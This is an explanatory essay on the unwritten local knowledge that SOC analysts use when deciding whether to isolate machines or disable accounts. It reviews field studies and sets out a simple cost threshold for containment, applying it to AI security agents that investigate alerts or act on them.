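# What unwritten organizational knowledge security agents lack, and how it can be supplied

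## What is a containment decision, and what makes knowledge about an organization tacit?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for intrusions and responds to them. Its analysts work mostly from alerts, automatic notices that some activity matched a rule or looked unusual. Sometimes an analyst has to act on an alert before anyone fully understands what happened, by cutting a machine off from the network, disabling an account or blocking an address. Security staff call this containment. Containment limits what the intruder can do, but it also stops something the organization was using, so whether to do it depends on facts about that organization. Many of those facts are unwritten, which matters more now that AI systems investigate alerts and sometimes act on them.

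*Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, 2009) illustrates one such decision with a Tuesday in the work of Marcus, a composite analyst. The researchers built his day from events that working analysts had described to them in interviews.

Marcus arrives to find 38 alerts from the night. He immediately dismisses several, including web server attacks on a machine he knows doesn't run one. Two look serious, and the more recent one concerns the company's mail server. The attack came in through a port that the company leaves open so traveling staff can connect. A patch for the weakness exists, but nobody has applied it. Marcus captures the mail server's traffic for twenty minutes and sees the server sending files over FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, to a machine he has never seen before. The firewall allows outgoing FTP because employees often need to fetch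 files from clients.

Marcus phones Dave, who runs the firewall, and asks him to block the attacker. He expects that the attacker could be back from another address within minutes, but the block gives him some time. He then reads the server's logs, finds that two hours are missing, and concludes that the attacker did get in. So he phones Jane, the network operator on duty, and asks her to unplug the server's network cable. He patches the backup mail server, which had the same vulnerability, brings it online, and writes to the whole company that email will be slower than normal. With the backup running, he has time to examine the disconnected server, which could take days.

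Several of the things Marcus relied on were nowhere in the alert:

- What the server was for. The company's daily work ran through it, and it stored sensitive information.
- That a backup existed. Because of it, pulling the cable cost the company slow email for a while instead of no email at all.
- Whom to phone. Dave could change the firewall rules and Jane could get to the cable.
- What traffic was ordinary. FTP leaving the network was routine there, so the protocol alone proved nothing. The unfamiliar destination was what bothered him.

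### From alert to response

Goodall and colleagues divide this work into four phases, which overlap a good deal in practice. In the first, monitoring, the analyst watches the detection system, the logs, and outside sources such as mailing lists about new attacks. The detection system can produce a huge number of alerts. One team they interviewed switched on every rule in Snort, a widely used open-source detection system, and collected two and a half million alerts in a couple of hours.

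In triage the analyst either dismisses an alert or decides how urgent it is, often within seconds. Most alerts are false alarms. One interviewee believed that neither of his two detection systems had ever flagged a real break-in. Triage already requires local knowledge, because the urgency of an attack depends on what the target machine does. Goodall and colleagues found that organizations rarely collect that information in one place. When they do, it soon goes out of date as staff move, upgrade and retire machines.

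Analysis is the slower work of finding out whether the alert is real and how bad it is. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in a university SOC. The analyst checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the internal machine that communicated with it, looks up that machine's name, and then works out which person it belongs to. Each answer supplies the next query, and analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another. Judging whether the alert is an intrusion or something harmless that triggered a rule takes up a small part of the time.

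The next step is response, which can be a stopgap, like Dave's firewall block or the unplugged cable, or a permanent repair, like a patch. Response also includes changes to the detection system. Marcus's second serious alert that day concerned a different server. He sent an instant message to the server's administrator, who replied that he had recently installed the relevant patch. Marcus then lowered the severity of that alert for the future. The detection rules would then show the lower setting, but not necessarily the conversation that led to it.

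An analyst usually makes a containment decision between triage and the end of analysis, while the evidence is still incomplete. The analyst must decide which machine or account to act on, how much of its activity to cut off and for how long, and whether they have the authority to do it.

### What containment does to a machine or a person

Many organizations handle incidents using guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and states that most incidents require some form of it. A containment measure may be an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary workaround limited to two weeks, or a permanent fix.

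Isolating a machine is probably the easiest action to picture. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* explains how isolation works in Defender for Endpoint, its product for protecting individual computers. The isolated machine loses its network connection except for a link to the Defender service, which keeps monitoring it. On Windows, the user sees a notice that the machine is offline. An administrator can release the machine at any time, and selective isolation can leave email and chat working. For a machine that Defender does not manage, another action makes the managed Windows machines around it stop exchanging traffic with it.

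Both actions can affect machines other than the one the analyst selected. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines under Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualization software, cuts off every virtual machine on it. Containing a router that other devices use as their gateway can take down their connections too, and Defender warns the analyst before allowing it. Some machines behind a web proxy may not recover properly from isolation. Defender can keep a few critical kinds of server running, such as the domain controllers that check logins, by blocking only particular ports and directions of traffic.

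Those safeguards work where the software can identify a machine's technical role, such as that of a router. But a finance department might run the payroll from one particular workstation on the last Thursday of the month, and the software has no obvious way to detect that unless someone has recorded it. The analyst can reverse the isolation, but if the workstation isn't released until Friday, the payroll will be late.

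Blocking an address stops traffic to or from it, including any legitimate traffic. Disabling an account locks out the person who uses it as well as the intruder who stole the password, and may break automated jobs that sign in with the same account. (NIST lists disabled accounts under eradication, the later work of removing an intruder's footholds, but an analyst may well do it earlier to stop an intrusion from spreading.)

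An analyst who has the technical access to isolate a machine may still need someone else's approval to do it. NIST advises organizations to state in their policy which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that senior leadership may make the decision to shut down critical services. It also lists system owners, the people responsible for particular systems, among those whose views on priorities may be valuable.

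### Agents that report and agents that act

A security agent is an AI system that uses a language model to investigate alerts with tools, and that may also carry out containment. The system that Banstola and colleagues put into the university SOC only investigates. An analyst gives it a ticket number. The model identifies what information is missing, calls a tool to get it, reads the result, and repeats this until it can draft a report for the analyst to review. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a similar agent that queries log sources to put an alert in context, and measures how accurately the agent separates real intrusions from false alarms.

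Adding a function that isolates a machine turns such an agent into one that can act. The model may be the same, but mistakes become more serious because the agent can take a machine offline based on a wrong conclusion before a person has checked it.

Automatic containment is older than language models. Goodall and colleagues noted in 2009 that fully automated systems were rarely a complete solution, partly because responding to an inaccurate alert could damage the organization. But NIST suggests that organizations consider automating some actions, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, while also letting staff choose actions manually. Microsoft has added device isolation to the automatic attack disruption in Defender. Its example is an attack at QNET in which the intruder used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch malicious code, which can look like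 an administrator's ordinary work. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Tests Automatic Device Isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, the preview covered only managed end-user workstations. That seems a sensible place to start, since isolating a workstation usually affects only one person, rather than everyone who uses a mail server.

The pressure to let software act has grown because attackers have automated their side. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes intruders who use frameworks driven by language models to work faster and against more organizations, with numerous incidents in US government bodies and critical infrastructure. CISA adds that the tactics and the targeted weaknesses have not changed, and its advice includes identifying system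 owners and preparing containment actions beforehand. In Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026), a security executive describes the person at a small water utility who receives such a warning at 2 a.m. and may have to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Even faster software cannot work that out without facts about the plant.

### What makes knowledge tacit

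The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually cannot explain how. Similarly, one of Goodall's analysts said he could tell if something was going on because he knew the network.

In *Capturing Tacit Knowledge in Security Operation Centers*, Cho, Happa and Creese (2020) apply the idea to SOC analysts. They write that as analysts gain experience, they set priorities faster but find it harder to articulate, or even notice, the knowledge they rely on. New analysts lack the context to follow what their colleagues communicate early in an incident, which may delay containment.

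Polanyi's slogan leaves open whether people could never put the knowledge into words or just haven't been asked to yet. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins separated three kinds of tacit knowledge by how hard they are to put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is the easiest kind to make explicit. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason": somebody is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. He had seen this in the 1970s among British laboratories trying to copy a new design of laser. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* recounts that the published papers were detailed, down to manufacturers' part numbers. Yet no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had spent time with people who had already built a working laser.

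Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, and the standard example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. According to Polanyi's formula, a rider stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human rides by calculating this, but Collins points out that a robot with quick enough reactions might.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by taking part in the group's life. Collins again uses the example of a cyclist, who in traffic has to know how to make eye contact with drivers at a junction. The conventions for this in Amsterdam don't work in Delhi. Collins holds that we can't currently foresee any way to make this kind of knowledge explicit, though he allows that a future discovery about how societies work could change that.

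Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that the relational kind does not belong in the scheme. If one person knows a fact and has not told a colleague, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is ignorant, so the fact is tacit for neither. Thornton's criticism, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, concerns the laser story, in which the length of one electrical lead turned out to matter. The early builders got it right by copying short leads from working models, without knowing why, and Thornton asks in what sense anybody *knew* about the lead.

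Taber is probably right about the word, but an agent that has only documents to go on lacks any fact that people have not stated, including those they could have. Collins himself says that the kinds look and feel alike until somebody speaks up. For security work it is therefore practical to count as tacit whatever people use in their work and have not stated, whether or not they could state it. Thornton's question shows what this definition leaves out. Marcus had helped to configure the mail server but did not know that its patch was missing, and as far as the story goes neither did anyone else, so someone had to inspect the machine to find out.

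On this reading, most of what Marcus knew was relational. Someone could say in a sentence that a backup existed, that Dave ran the firewall, or that employees fetched files from clients by FTP. But there are a great many such facts, and nobody thinks to mention them until an incident makes them relevant.

Somatic knowledge matters least. The analyst who said that he knew the network also kept a small window of scrolling alerts at the edge of his vision, and looked more closely when it sped up. A program can count the alerts, so it doesn't need peripheral vision. It does need to know that more than a few alerts a minute is unusual on his network, while two hundred a minute is normal on some others, but the analyst could tell it that.

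It is harder to say what counts as collective knowledge. It plausibly includes how much disruption a company will accept for the sake of caution, or how strong a suspicion must be before an analyst wakes a colleague. Taber doubts Collins's claim that such knowledge must stay tacit, because if people can pick up the cues, somebody could in principle write them down and program them into a machine. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, make a narrower argument about access. Physicists whom Collins had surveyed dismissed a well-written fringe paper largely because of what they had absorbed from talk inside a closed group of experts, and language models, which draw on written text, do not currently have access to that talk. Collins and Thorne write about science, but a SOC and the administrators around it are also a small group that settles much of its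 business by phone. They also credit the models' progress on reasoning puzzles to changes in the available text rather than to better reasoning. That claim is much more doubtful, but the argument about access does not depend on it. However well a model reasons, it cannot deduce from general knowledge of computer security that this company has a second mail server, or that Dave will pick up the phone at that hour.

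## What have researchers who worked alongside analysts found?

Most of what researchers know about analysts' unwritten knowledge comes from interviews, but one group had students take jobs as analysts. The difference matters because people don't always describe accurately how they make decisions. Cho and colleagues cite a study of nurses who handled emergency phone calls. Researchers questioned the nurses immediately after each call and found that their actions were appropriate but their explanations were often wrong. If analysts are similar, interviews can show that local knowledge matters to them, but are less reliable for finding out what that knowledge is and how they use it.

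### Knowing what is normal

*I know my network* (Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, 2004) is an exploratory field study of analysts' expertise. It found that analysts solved many problems with other people, contrary to the common assumption that they worked alone, and that their software did nothing to support this collaboration.

Goodall and colleagues based their 2009 work, which includes the story of Marcus, on eleven interviews, two focus groups of six analysts each, a year of posts to an intrusion detection mailing list (1,178 messages), and a survey that 54 analysts answered. Where they could, they interviewed analysts at their workplaces and asked them to demonstrate their tools. They kept recruiting until new interviews stopped producing new themes, then used the survey to check their results with more people. Most of the interviewees were system or network administrators who did security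 work among other duties.

All of them stressed what the researchers call situated knowledge, meaning knowledge of one particular network and organization rather than general security expertise. *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection*, a companion paper from the same field study, discusses both situated expertise and expertise in the field as a whole. An analyst needs situated knowledge because activity that is normal on one network may be a sign of an attack on another.

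The analysts kept this knowledge in their heads, apart from a few notes on scraps of paper. Many wanted a baseline, a systematic record of past traffic and alerts to compare new activity with, but few were collecting one. Instead they relied on recognizing attacks or source addresses they had seen before. That worked reasonably well for many interviewees, but Goodall and colleagues expected it to stop working as networks grew and more people shared the job of running them.

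Goodall and colleagues also noticed that the knowledge came from administering systems. Somebody who set up a web server knows which services it runs and which patches it has, and somebody who wrote the access rules on a network switch knows which parts of the network shouldn't reach the important servers. They therefore recommended rotating staff between administration and security, and warned that people who only did intrusion detection wouldn't learn enough about the network. If they are right, much of the knowledge is a by-product of other work, which would help explain why nobody writes it down for the security team.

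Analysts shared general knowledge with strangers, mostly through mailing lists whose archives any member could search. When a new worm appeared, one of them would work out how to recognize it and post the answer. For local facts, such as what Marcus's mail server was for, analysts had to ask particular people in their own organization. One interviewee's team would block outside access once they were confident that an attack was real, and contact the machine's owner if the attack seemed to have succeeded. Another interviewee, who ran several dozen machines for a small company as well as watching for intrusions, said the first step would probably be to unplug the machine. Because this analyst was also the administrator, there was less need to ask anyone.

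The findings above come from what analysts said about their own work. *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection* (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015) reports an experiment instead. People with and without knowledge of computer security used a simplified detection system for a small simulated network to pick out malicious events and decide whether a whole sequence of events amounted to an attack. Those with security knowledge recognized more of the malicious events and mistook fewer harmless ones for malicious. They could also tell different types of attack apart, which the novices couldn't. But their knowledge helped them less in judging whether a sequence was an attack.

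Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that accurate decisions also require situated knowledge of the network at hand. A later paper, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), describes their result more strongly, saying that knowledge of the specific network affected accuracy more than general expertise did. The weaker reading seems safer, because their study compared people with more and less general knowledge, and situated knowledge seems a plausible explanation for what general knowledge failed to do. The result is still useful evidence because it agrees with the interviews and doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own thinking.

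Knowing a network well can also mislead people. The 2023 paper describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which participants learned to judge alarms from one of two sets, one with 52% real alarms and the other with 12%. Both groups then judged new alarms, of which 32% were real. The group that had learned on the 52% set caught more of the real threats and raised fewer false alarms. Goodall's interviewee whose detection systems had, as far as he knew, never caught a real break-in presumably knew exactly what a false alarm looked like on his network but had little practice recognizing a real one.

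### Taking the job

In an early talk about the student project, Xinming Ou, a computer scientist who helped run it, described three students who handled incident tickets, managed firewalls and maintained antivirus products in a university's IT security office. Over four and a half years, seven students took jobs in five SOCs, two at universities and three at companies. Michael Wesch, an anthropologist, trained them in participant observation, in which a researcher joins a group, does its work and records what happens. Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues (2014) report in *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* that each student kept a daily journal of incidents and conversations, was told to record facts and leave out opinions, and discussed the notes with the whole team every week.

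They chose this method partly because analysts are busy, and partly because analysts don't trust researchers enough to tell them much. The project's literature review, *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity*, mentions an earlier group that had hoped to shadow security staff but couldn't persuade anyone to agree. According to Cho and colleagues, Sundaramurthy's team earned trust over more than fifteen months by being on site, doing a share of the work, and building tools the analysts could use.

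The SOCs varied widely. One company's SOC had 22 analysts, who worked in shifts around the clock and watched about 350,000 devices. The university had about 50,000 devices online at any time and a team of four, who also handled firewall requests and compliance. In the large corporate SOC, new analysts first studied subjects such as network protocols through reading and exercises. They then spent several weeks watching experienced analysts process alerts and asking them questions, after which the experienced analysts watched them work. The whole process took at least two months. So the company could teach general computing knowledge through a self-study course, but it relied on people sitting next to each other to teach the rest.

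New analysts apparently need to do the work as well as watch it. Staff at the university thought that sitting and taking notes while somebody else worked was ineffective, and preferred to give newcomers part of the job. More than half of the analysts Cho and colleagues interviewed preferred watching and learning to reading guidelines, but one of them said that "sitting over someone's shoulder is good for a little while" and that you then have to do it yourself.

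One incident at the large company shows what a student could learn on the job. After an alert that a server had delivered a file that attacked a weakness in Java, the student, working as a junior analyst, opened the server's website and found an odd page with a single link. Malware scanners flagged the linked file, so the student reported the server to the operations manager as probably compromised. The manager then asked the student to check the logs for every machine in that subnet, because intruders had previously taken over machines in that type of subnet all together. The student found that a few other machines there were exchanging suspicious traffic.

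The alert concerned one server, and a response limited to that server would have missed the others. The investigation widened because the manager remembered a fact about the network's history. Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe this as an example of contextual knowledge and a hunch. In Collins's terms, the knowledge was probably relational, because the manager could state it in a sentence and did so as soon as it became relevant. This is only one incident, but an interviewer could easily have missed the fact, since the manager might not have thought of the subnet without the alert.

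### The right thing and the required thing

In *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too*, Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017) write that after years of interviews and short visits, they had expected urgent investigations and creative teamwork. Instead, their first student fieldworker was bored and burned out within a few weeks. He matched records from different parts of 70 gigabytes of daily logs to find out when and where each malware infection had happened. Each case took about ten minutes, and he had at least fifteen a day.

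The team came to attribute this boredom to a conflict between "the right thing" and "the required thing". A SOC has to protect the organization, but it also has to convince senior management that it is worth the money, so it produces numbers such as how many tickets each analyst closes in a day. The team illustrates the result with Adam, a composite like Marcus. Adam gets an alert, looks up the written procedure, and sends the machine to be re-imaged (wiped and reinstalled). He feels guilty because he can't pursue what he thinks would be a better plan. When he was new, he tried to investigate more, but was repeatedly told he had no access. Now he escalates anything difficult and closes the rest. When he complains to his manager that a search tool has failed him again, the manager tells him to document it.

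Adam's tickets would show that he followed the procedure, but not his doubts about it or whatever he knew that made another plan better.

Written procedures help new analysts and let a team coordinate, and Sundaramurthy and colleagues don't reject them. But procedures hinder analysts who have learned more than the procedures cover and aren't allowed to depart from them. Attacks also change faster than documents. In the phishing campaigns the fieldworkers dealt with, attackers changed their techniques almost every week.

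The researchers then tried to fix the tedious part of the job. With the analysts, they built a simple tool that collected the basic facts about each infection (what happened, to whom, when and where) and filled in the ticket, which cut ten minutes of work to ten seconds and left people to work out how and why. But the manager noticed how easy the tool looked and told the team's compliance analyst to respond to malware as well, which wasn't part of his job. The tool was still too technical for him, and that isn't easy to admit to a manager. When the researchers found out, they redesigned the interface with him.

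In *Turning Contradictions into Innovations* (2016), the team generalizes from cases like this one after three and a half years of fieldwork. They argue that new technology succeeds in a SOC only if it resolves conflicts between people's goals, including requirements nobody has voiced. That is a strong claim to base on five workplaces, and the researchers were judging tools they had built themselves. Still, the compliance analyst's case shows what researchers can learn by doing the job, since he probably wouldn't have told a visiting interviewer that he couldn't use a tool everyone else found simple.

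### What analysts would do and what they should do

Cho and colleagues interviewed ten analysts from six UK organizations, for about forty minutes each, and asked them directly about the gap between practice and procedure. They gave the analysts three imaginary incidents: attackers flooding a national grocery chain's website with traffic and making it unusable, malware on the laptop of someone who maintained control systems at a power plant, and ransomware spreading through a large hospital.

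For the grocery chain, the analysts chose their next steps from a list based on official British and American guidance, and said whether their choice differed from what they should do. Two analysts who would check the logs first said it did, as did three who would block some of the traffic. The researchers didn't ask why, in case people felt uncomfortable explaining themselves on a recording, so the reasons are unknown. Blocking traffic is containment, and an analyst who does it against the rules may know something about the client that the rules leave out, or may just be taking a shortcut.

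The true gap may well be wider than this. Cho and colleagues suspect that some participants gave textbook answers to be helpful or to appear correct. Someone trying to appear correct would probably not volunteer that they ignore the procedure.

The hospital case produced the clearest example of a local fact changing a containment decision. The analysts wanted to stop the ransomware from spreading even before they understood it, so they would first disconnect infected devices. But they couldn't simply disconnect a device that was part of a safety-critical system, and would pass that task to forensic specialists. Whether a device is safety-critical depends on what the hospital uses it for, which the ransomware warning on its screen wouldn't necessarily show. The scenario was easier than a real incident in one respect, because the researchers had assured everyone that none of the alerts were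 false. The analysts therefore never had to weigh a possible false alarm against the harm of cutting off a working device.

Participants at the power plant were evenly split on whether three suspicious signs belonged to one event. Once the malware was confirmed, all of them would act immediately, first isolating the laptop and any other infected device. Nobody seems to have hesitated over the laptop as they did over the safety-critical device.

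In the grocery case, the analysts would check whether the client had backup servers it could keep trading on. One analyst said that management had to know about the attack because somebody would eventually have to make a business decision. When participants would involve the most senior people varied with their experience. Those with less than five years in a SOC quickly answered that every one of these incidents had to be escalated to that level, and they seemed to have no consistent threshold for what was serious enough. Analysts may learn such a threshold on the job, but a sample of ten can't establish that.

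All the participants agreed that a SOC needs a knowledge base, a shared collection of procedures and notes on past incidents. Yet more than half said that most analysts stop relying on it within months of joining. One considered playbooks, the written procedures for particular kinds of incident, rather obsolete because they cover only threats that somebody has already seen. The participant who relied on playbooks most in the scenarios was the one with no hands-on role in responding to incidents. Together with Adam's story, this suggests that a SOC's documents mostly describe how a beginner should work there and are probably a poor guide to how its best analysts make decisions.

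### What managers and analysts disagree about

Adam and the compliance analyst both had managers who didn't understand their difficulties. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) looked for such differences between analysts and managers. They invited 57 people and interviewed the 18 who agreed, for about 45 minutes each. These were eight analysts and ten managers from six industries, including pairs who worked together. The researchers then compared the shares of analysts and managers who considered each issue a problem in their SOC.

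| Problem in the SOC | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Performance metrics that don't work | 50% | 10% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |
| Low visibility of devices and network | 71% | 60% |

Each percentage is based on the very few people who answered that question. For example, the 20% of analysts who complained about slow response must be one person out of five. The table is most useful as a list of topics on which the two groups seem to have different views.

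Automation is the most relevant of these topics for security agents. One manager's SOC had to deal with the most urgent attacks within 30 minutes. It met its various time limits 87% of the time, and he was unhappy with that. When the interviewer asked what would improve the figure, he answered "automation." In another interview, an analyst complained that managers treated automation as more important than the work itself and didn't realize they were getting lower quality. Both could be right, because a team can meet its time limit even if it isolates the wrong machine.

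Analysts and managers also disagreed about the quality of the reports from their systems. Two analysts said the reports lacked context, and one of them wasted a lot of time working out how the information fitted the infrastructure. Their managers thought the reports were fine. The gap may be larger than it appeared in the interviews, because some managers chose which of their analysts took part.

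The most common complaint, on which the two groups mostly agreed, was that they couldn't see the whole network. Administrators connected new devices without reporting them. At one global company, employees would just install a router to get something working. One interviewee at a university expected every student to bring at least four devices to class, which made a complete list of machines impossible. When an incident occurred there, the team looked for the person who had logged in rather than the machine. A manager whose company provided security for others blamed slow response on the lack of a full asset inventory, a record of which machines exist, what they do and who owns them. Goodall and colleagues had found a similar lack of records ten years earlier.

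None of the analysts said their situational awareness was low, even though most said they couldn't see the whole network. These answers can both be true because Kokulu and colleagues use "situational awareness" to mean understanding the organization's mission, one's own responsibilities and the likely attackers, and a person can know all that without having a list of machines. It's also possible that analysts overrate how well they know their organization.

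### Containment seen from the triage desk

The researchers saw a lot of triage, but hardly any of them watched someone decide whether to take a machine offline. This is partly because of where they worked. In the large corporate SOC, the student was a Level 1 analyst, who had three minutes to deal with an alert before passing it to a colleague for a closer look. If a machine needed blocking, or if nobody knew whose it was, the analysts filed a ticket with the networking team. The SOC learned about re-imaged machines by email. At the university, too, the networking office sometimes blocked machines. An analyst at an outside security provider told Kokulu and colleagues that his team only detected incidents and the customer took the final action.

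In such places, the person who judges how much harm an interruption would do may be a network engineer or the system's owner. The students didn't hold those jobs, and neither Cho nor Kokulu recruited people who did. Many of Goodall's interviewees did run machines, but they were describing past events. One respondent to his survey, asked about a memorable attack, said she took the system offline. She didn't say what else depended on that system or whether she asked anybody first.

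The workplaces were also few, and the fieldwork ended before SOCs began using AI agents. More recent research with such agents, like the work of Banstola and colleagues in a university SOC, adds direct observation of investigations, but their agent had no power to contain anything. The early student reports covered just over two months, about as long as the large company took to train a new analyst, so they are good evidence of what a newcomer notices and has to learn but much weaker evidence of how an experienced person decides to shut something down.

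## Which unwritten facts change what should be contained?

The field studies report many local facts but few containment decisions, so they don't show which facts matter most when someone decides whether to take a machine offline. One way to find out is to start with a simple rule for that decision and work out which facts would change the result.

### When containment is worth the interruption

Let p be the probability that a machine or account is compromised, D the damage that containment would avert if it is, and C the organization's loss while the machine or its user can't work. Containment causes the loss C whether or not the alert is right, while doing nothing causes an expected loss of pD. The analyst should therefore contain when pD is greater than C, which means when p is above the threshold p* = C/D.

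Here are two examples. All the dollar figures are invented.

| | Laptop | Payment server at month end |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption cost (C) | $200 | $400,000 |
| Damage averted (D) | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold (p* = C/D) | 0.4% | 40% |
| Average damage averted if p = 10% | $5,000 | $100,000 |

Suppose the same alert appears on both machines and has a 10% chance of being real on each. Isolating the laptop costs $200 and averts $5,000 of damage on average, so the analyst should do it. Isolating the server costs $400,000 and averts $100,000 on average, so the analyst should leave it running and look for more evidence. An agent that protected the most valuable machine first would wrongly prioritize isolating the server over the laptop, because a compromise of the server would do twenty times as much damage.

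*From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form for software that isolates networks automatically. Its example is the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The paper puts the cost of containment at $15 million and the expected loss at about $93 million, which it multiplies by a 74% chance that the attack succeeds. This gives a threshold of about 22%, which rises to about 66% if containment costs $45 million.

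I wouldn't rely on those percentages, since the $93 million already includes the 74% chance, which the formula therefore counts twice.

A bigger problem is that much of the loss came from MGM's decision to shut down its own systems, which stopped reservations, room keys and slot machines. Hossain and Calboreanu count this interruption cost as damage that containment would have averted. How well the rule works depends on how well somebody knows what an interruption costs.

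Seven kinds of unwritten fact can change the result. Most are relational in Collins's sense, meaning that somebody could simply state them.

| Unwritten fact | What it mainly changes | Collins's kind |
|---|---|---|
| What is normal here | p | Mostly relational |
| Informal exceptions and planned tests | p | Relational |
| Which records are wrong | Whatever the record was used to estimate | Relational, if anyone knows |
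| What a system does and what depends on it | C and D | Relational |
| Timing | C, and sometimes p | Relational |
| Who owns a system and who may stop it | Who may act | Relational |
| How much disruption leaders will accept | How high the threshold should be | Collective |

### Is it really an intrusion?

The agent that Banstola and colleagues built for a university SOC labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule, which fires when a machine contacts a default address of Cloudflare's tunnel service. These tunnels let people on the internet reach a machine inside the network, so one can look like an intruder's back door. But students at the university run their own devices, and setting up tunnels is normal for them. The analysts knew this, but none of the agent's tools could supply it. An agent able to isolate machines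 might have disconnected students who had done nothing wrong.

The agent lacked a base rate, which is how often a given kind of alert turns out to be a real intrusion in this organization. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one tunnel alert in a thousand is real at the university, and one in five at a bank that forbids such tools. With the laptop's threshold of 0.4%, the agent should leave the student's laptop alone and isolate the banker's, although the two alerts are identical.

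Local knowledge can also make an alert more worrying. Goodall and colleagues tell the story of Marcus, whose second serious alert involved a connection from a machine overseas. The company had no overseas clients, and the address of the server under attack wasn't publicly known. An agent that didn't know those two facts might mistake the connection for a customer's and let an intruder carry on.

Software vendors can't know what is normal for each of their customers. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 people who write or manage detection rules. One described a vendor that decided to treat any use of SMB1, an old file-sharing protocol with known weaknesses, as malicious. Many companies still used SMB1 for legitimate work, and when the interviewee's team put the new rule into production, "it broke everything". The rule only produced alerts, but if it had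 blocked the traffic, it would have stopped those companies from sharing files.

Informal exceptions are harder to spot because they may concern a single account. *Security practitioners in context*, a study based on 21 interviews, describes a man who enabled an account after a phone request. When auditors examined the system, he had trouble justifying the account because he had no written record of the request. The study presents this as a record-keeping problem, but it would also be a problem for an agent, which could reasonably suspect an unexplained account. Disabling the account would lock out whoever had asked for it.

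In a planned penetration test, the organization pays people to attack it. The activity really is an attack, so technical evidence won't show that it is harmless. An agent that doesn't know about the test may disable accounts that employees also use. However, knowing about the test should lower p only for the machines, methods and hours the testers agreed to, because a real intruder could attack in the same week.

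Sometimes an exception depends on what else is happening. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a large technology company in which product launches, nightly backups and engineers' responses to incidents all resemble attacks. In one simulated attack, an insider uses an emergency privilege when there is no emergency. During a real emergency, using that privilege is part of an engineer's job, and an agent that disables the engineer's account prolongs the emergency.

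### Which records are wrong?

People often know that a record is unreliable but don't correct it, so an agent that looks up a fact may still get it wrong. Several of the people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed distrusted lists of attackers' addresses. One estimated that 99% of the addresses and domains in commercial rules were out of date, and had found entries three or four years old in a paid service. An attacker's old address may now belong to a harmless business. An agent that trusts the list will overestimate p and block that business.

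Records about the organization can also be wrong. One participant in *Security practitioners in context* had to ask human resources which accounts belonged to current staff, because no single database listed them. An agent that assumes every active account belongs to a current employee may underestimate p when an intruder uses a former employee's account.

An error in the asset inventory is more likely to affect C. Suppose the inventory lists a machine as a test server, but in the spring a team started using it for customers' orders. The agent will isolate it on weak evidence because interrupting a test server does almost no harm. The team could correct the mistake in one sentence, but only if somebody mentions the server to them.

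### What would the interruption cost?

The people who run a network don't always know which systems depend on which others. *Security practitioners in context* describes a practitioner whose monitoring system reported only that several systems were down. He and a colleague inspected the hardware, found nothing wrong, and suspected the devices that controlled upstream traffic. Then they brought in another specialist, who thought of a small switch that nobody was monitoring. They reset it and the network recovered.

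That was a fault, not an attack, but it shows that a dependency can be missing from the monitoring system and unknown to two experienced people. An agent that saw suspicious traffic from that switch would probably have expected isolating it to cause little disruption, and would have taken down the network.

D also depends on what a system does, since compromising a machine that stores sensitive data can do more damage. But D includes only the damage that containment would still prevent. Banstola and colleagues found two cases in which analysts agreed that an alert was malicious but deleted the agent's recommended action, because the firewall had already dropped the traffic or someone had already disabled the user. Containment would have prevented little further damage in these cases.

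Timing can change whether a machine should be isolated, even if the alert and the machine stay the same. At month end, interrupting the hypothetical payment server costs $400,000, so isolation is justified only if the alert has more than a 40% chance of being real. If the same interruption cost $40,000 mid-month, that threshold would fall to 4%, and an alert with a 10% chance of being real would justify isolation.

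During a product launch, an interruption costs the company more, and traffic is unusual for reasons that have nothing to do with an attack. An agent that doesn't know about the launch will therefore set C too low and p too high, and both errors make it more likely to isolate the order system when the company needs it most. The marketing department has known the date for months, but may have had no reason to tell the security team.

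### Who may decide, and how much disruption is acceptable?

Even with perfect estimates of p, C and D, an agent may not have the right to act on them. Some participants in *Security practitioners in context* described themselves as the "risk evaluator", who explains a risk to a "risk taker" on the business side. This division makes sense for containment because the analyst usually knows more about p, while the system owner knows more about C and has to live with the interruption.

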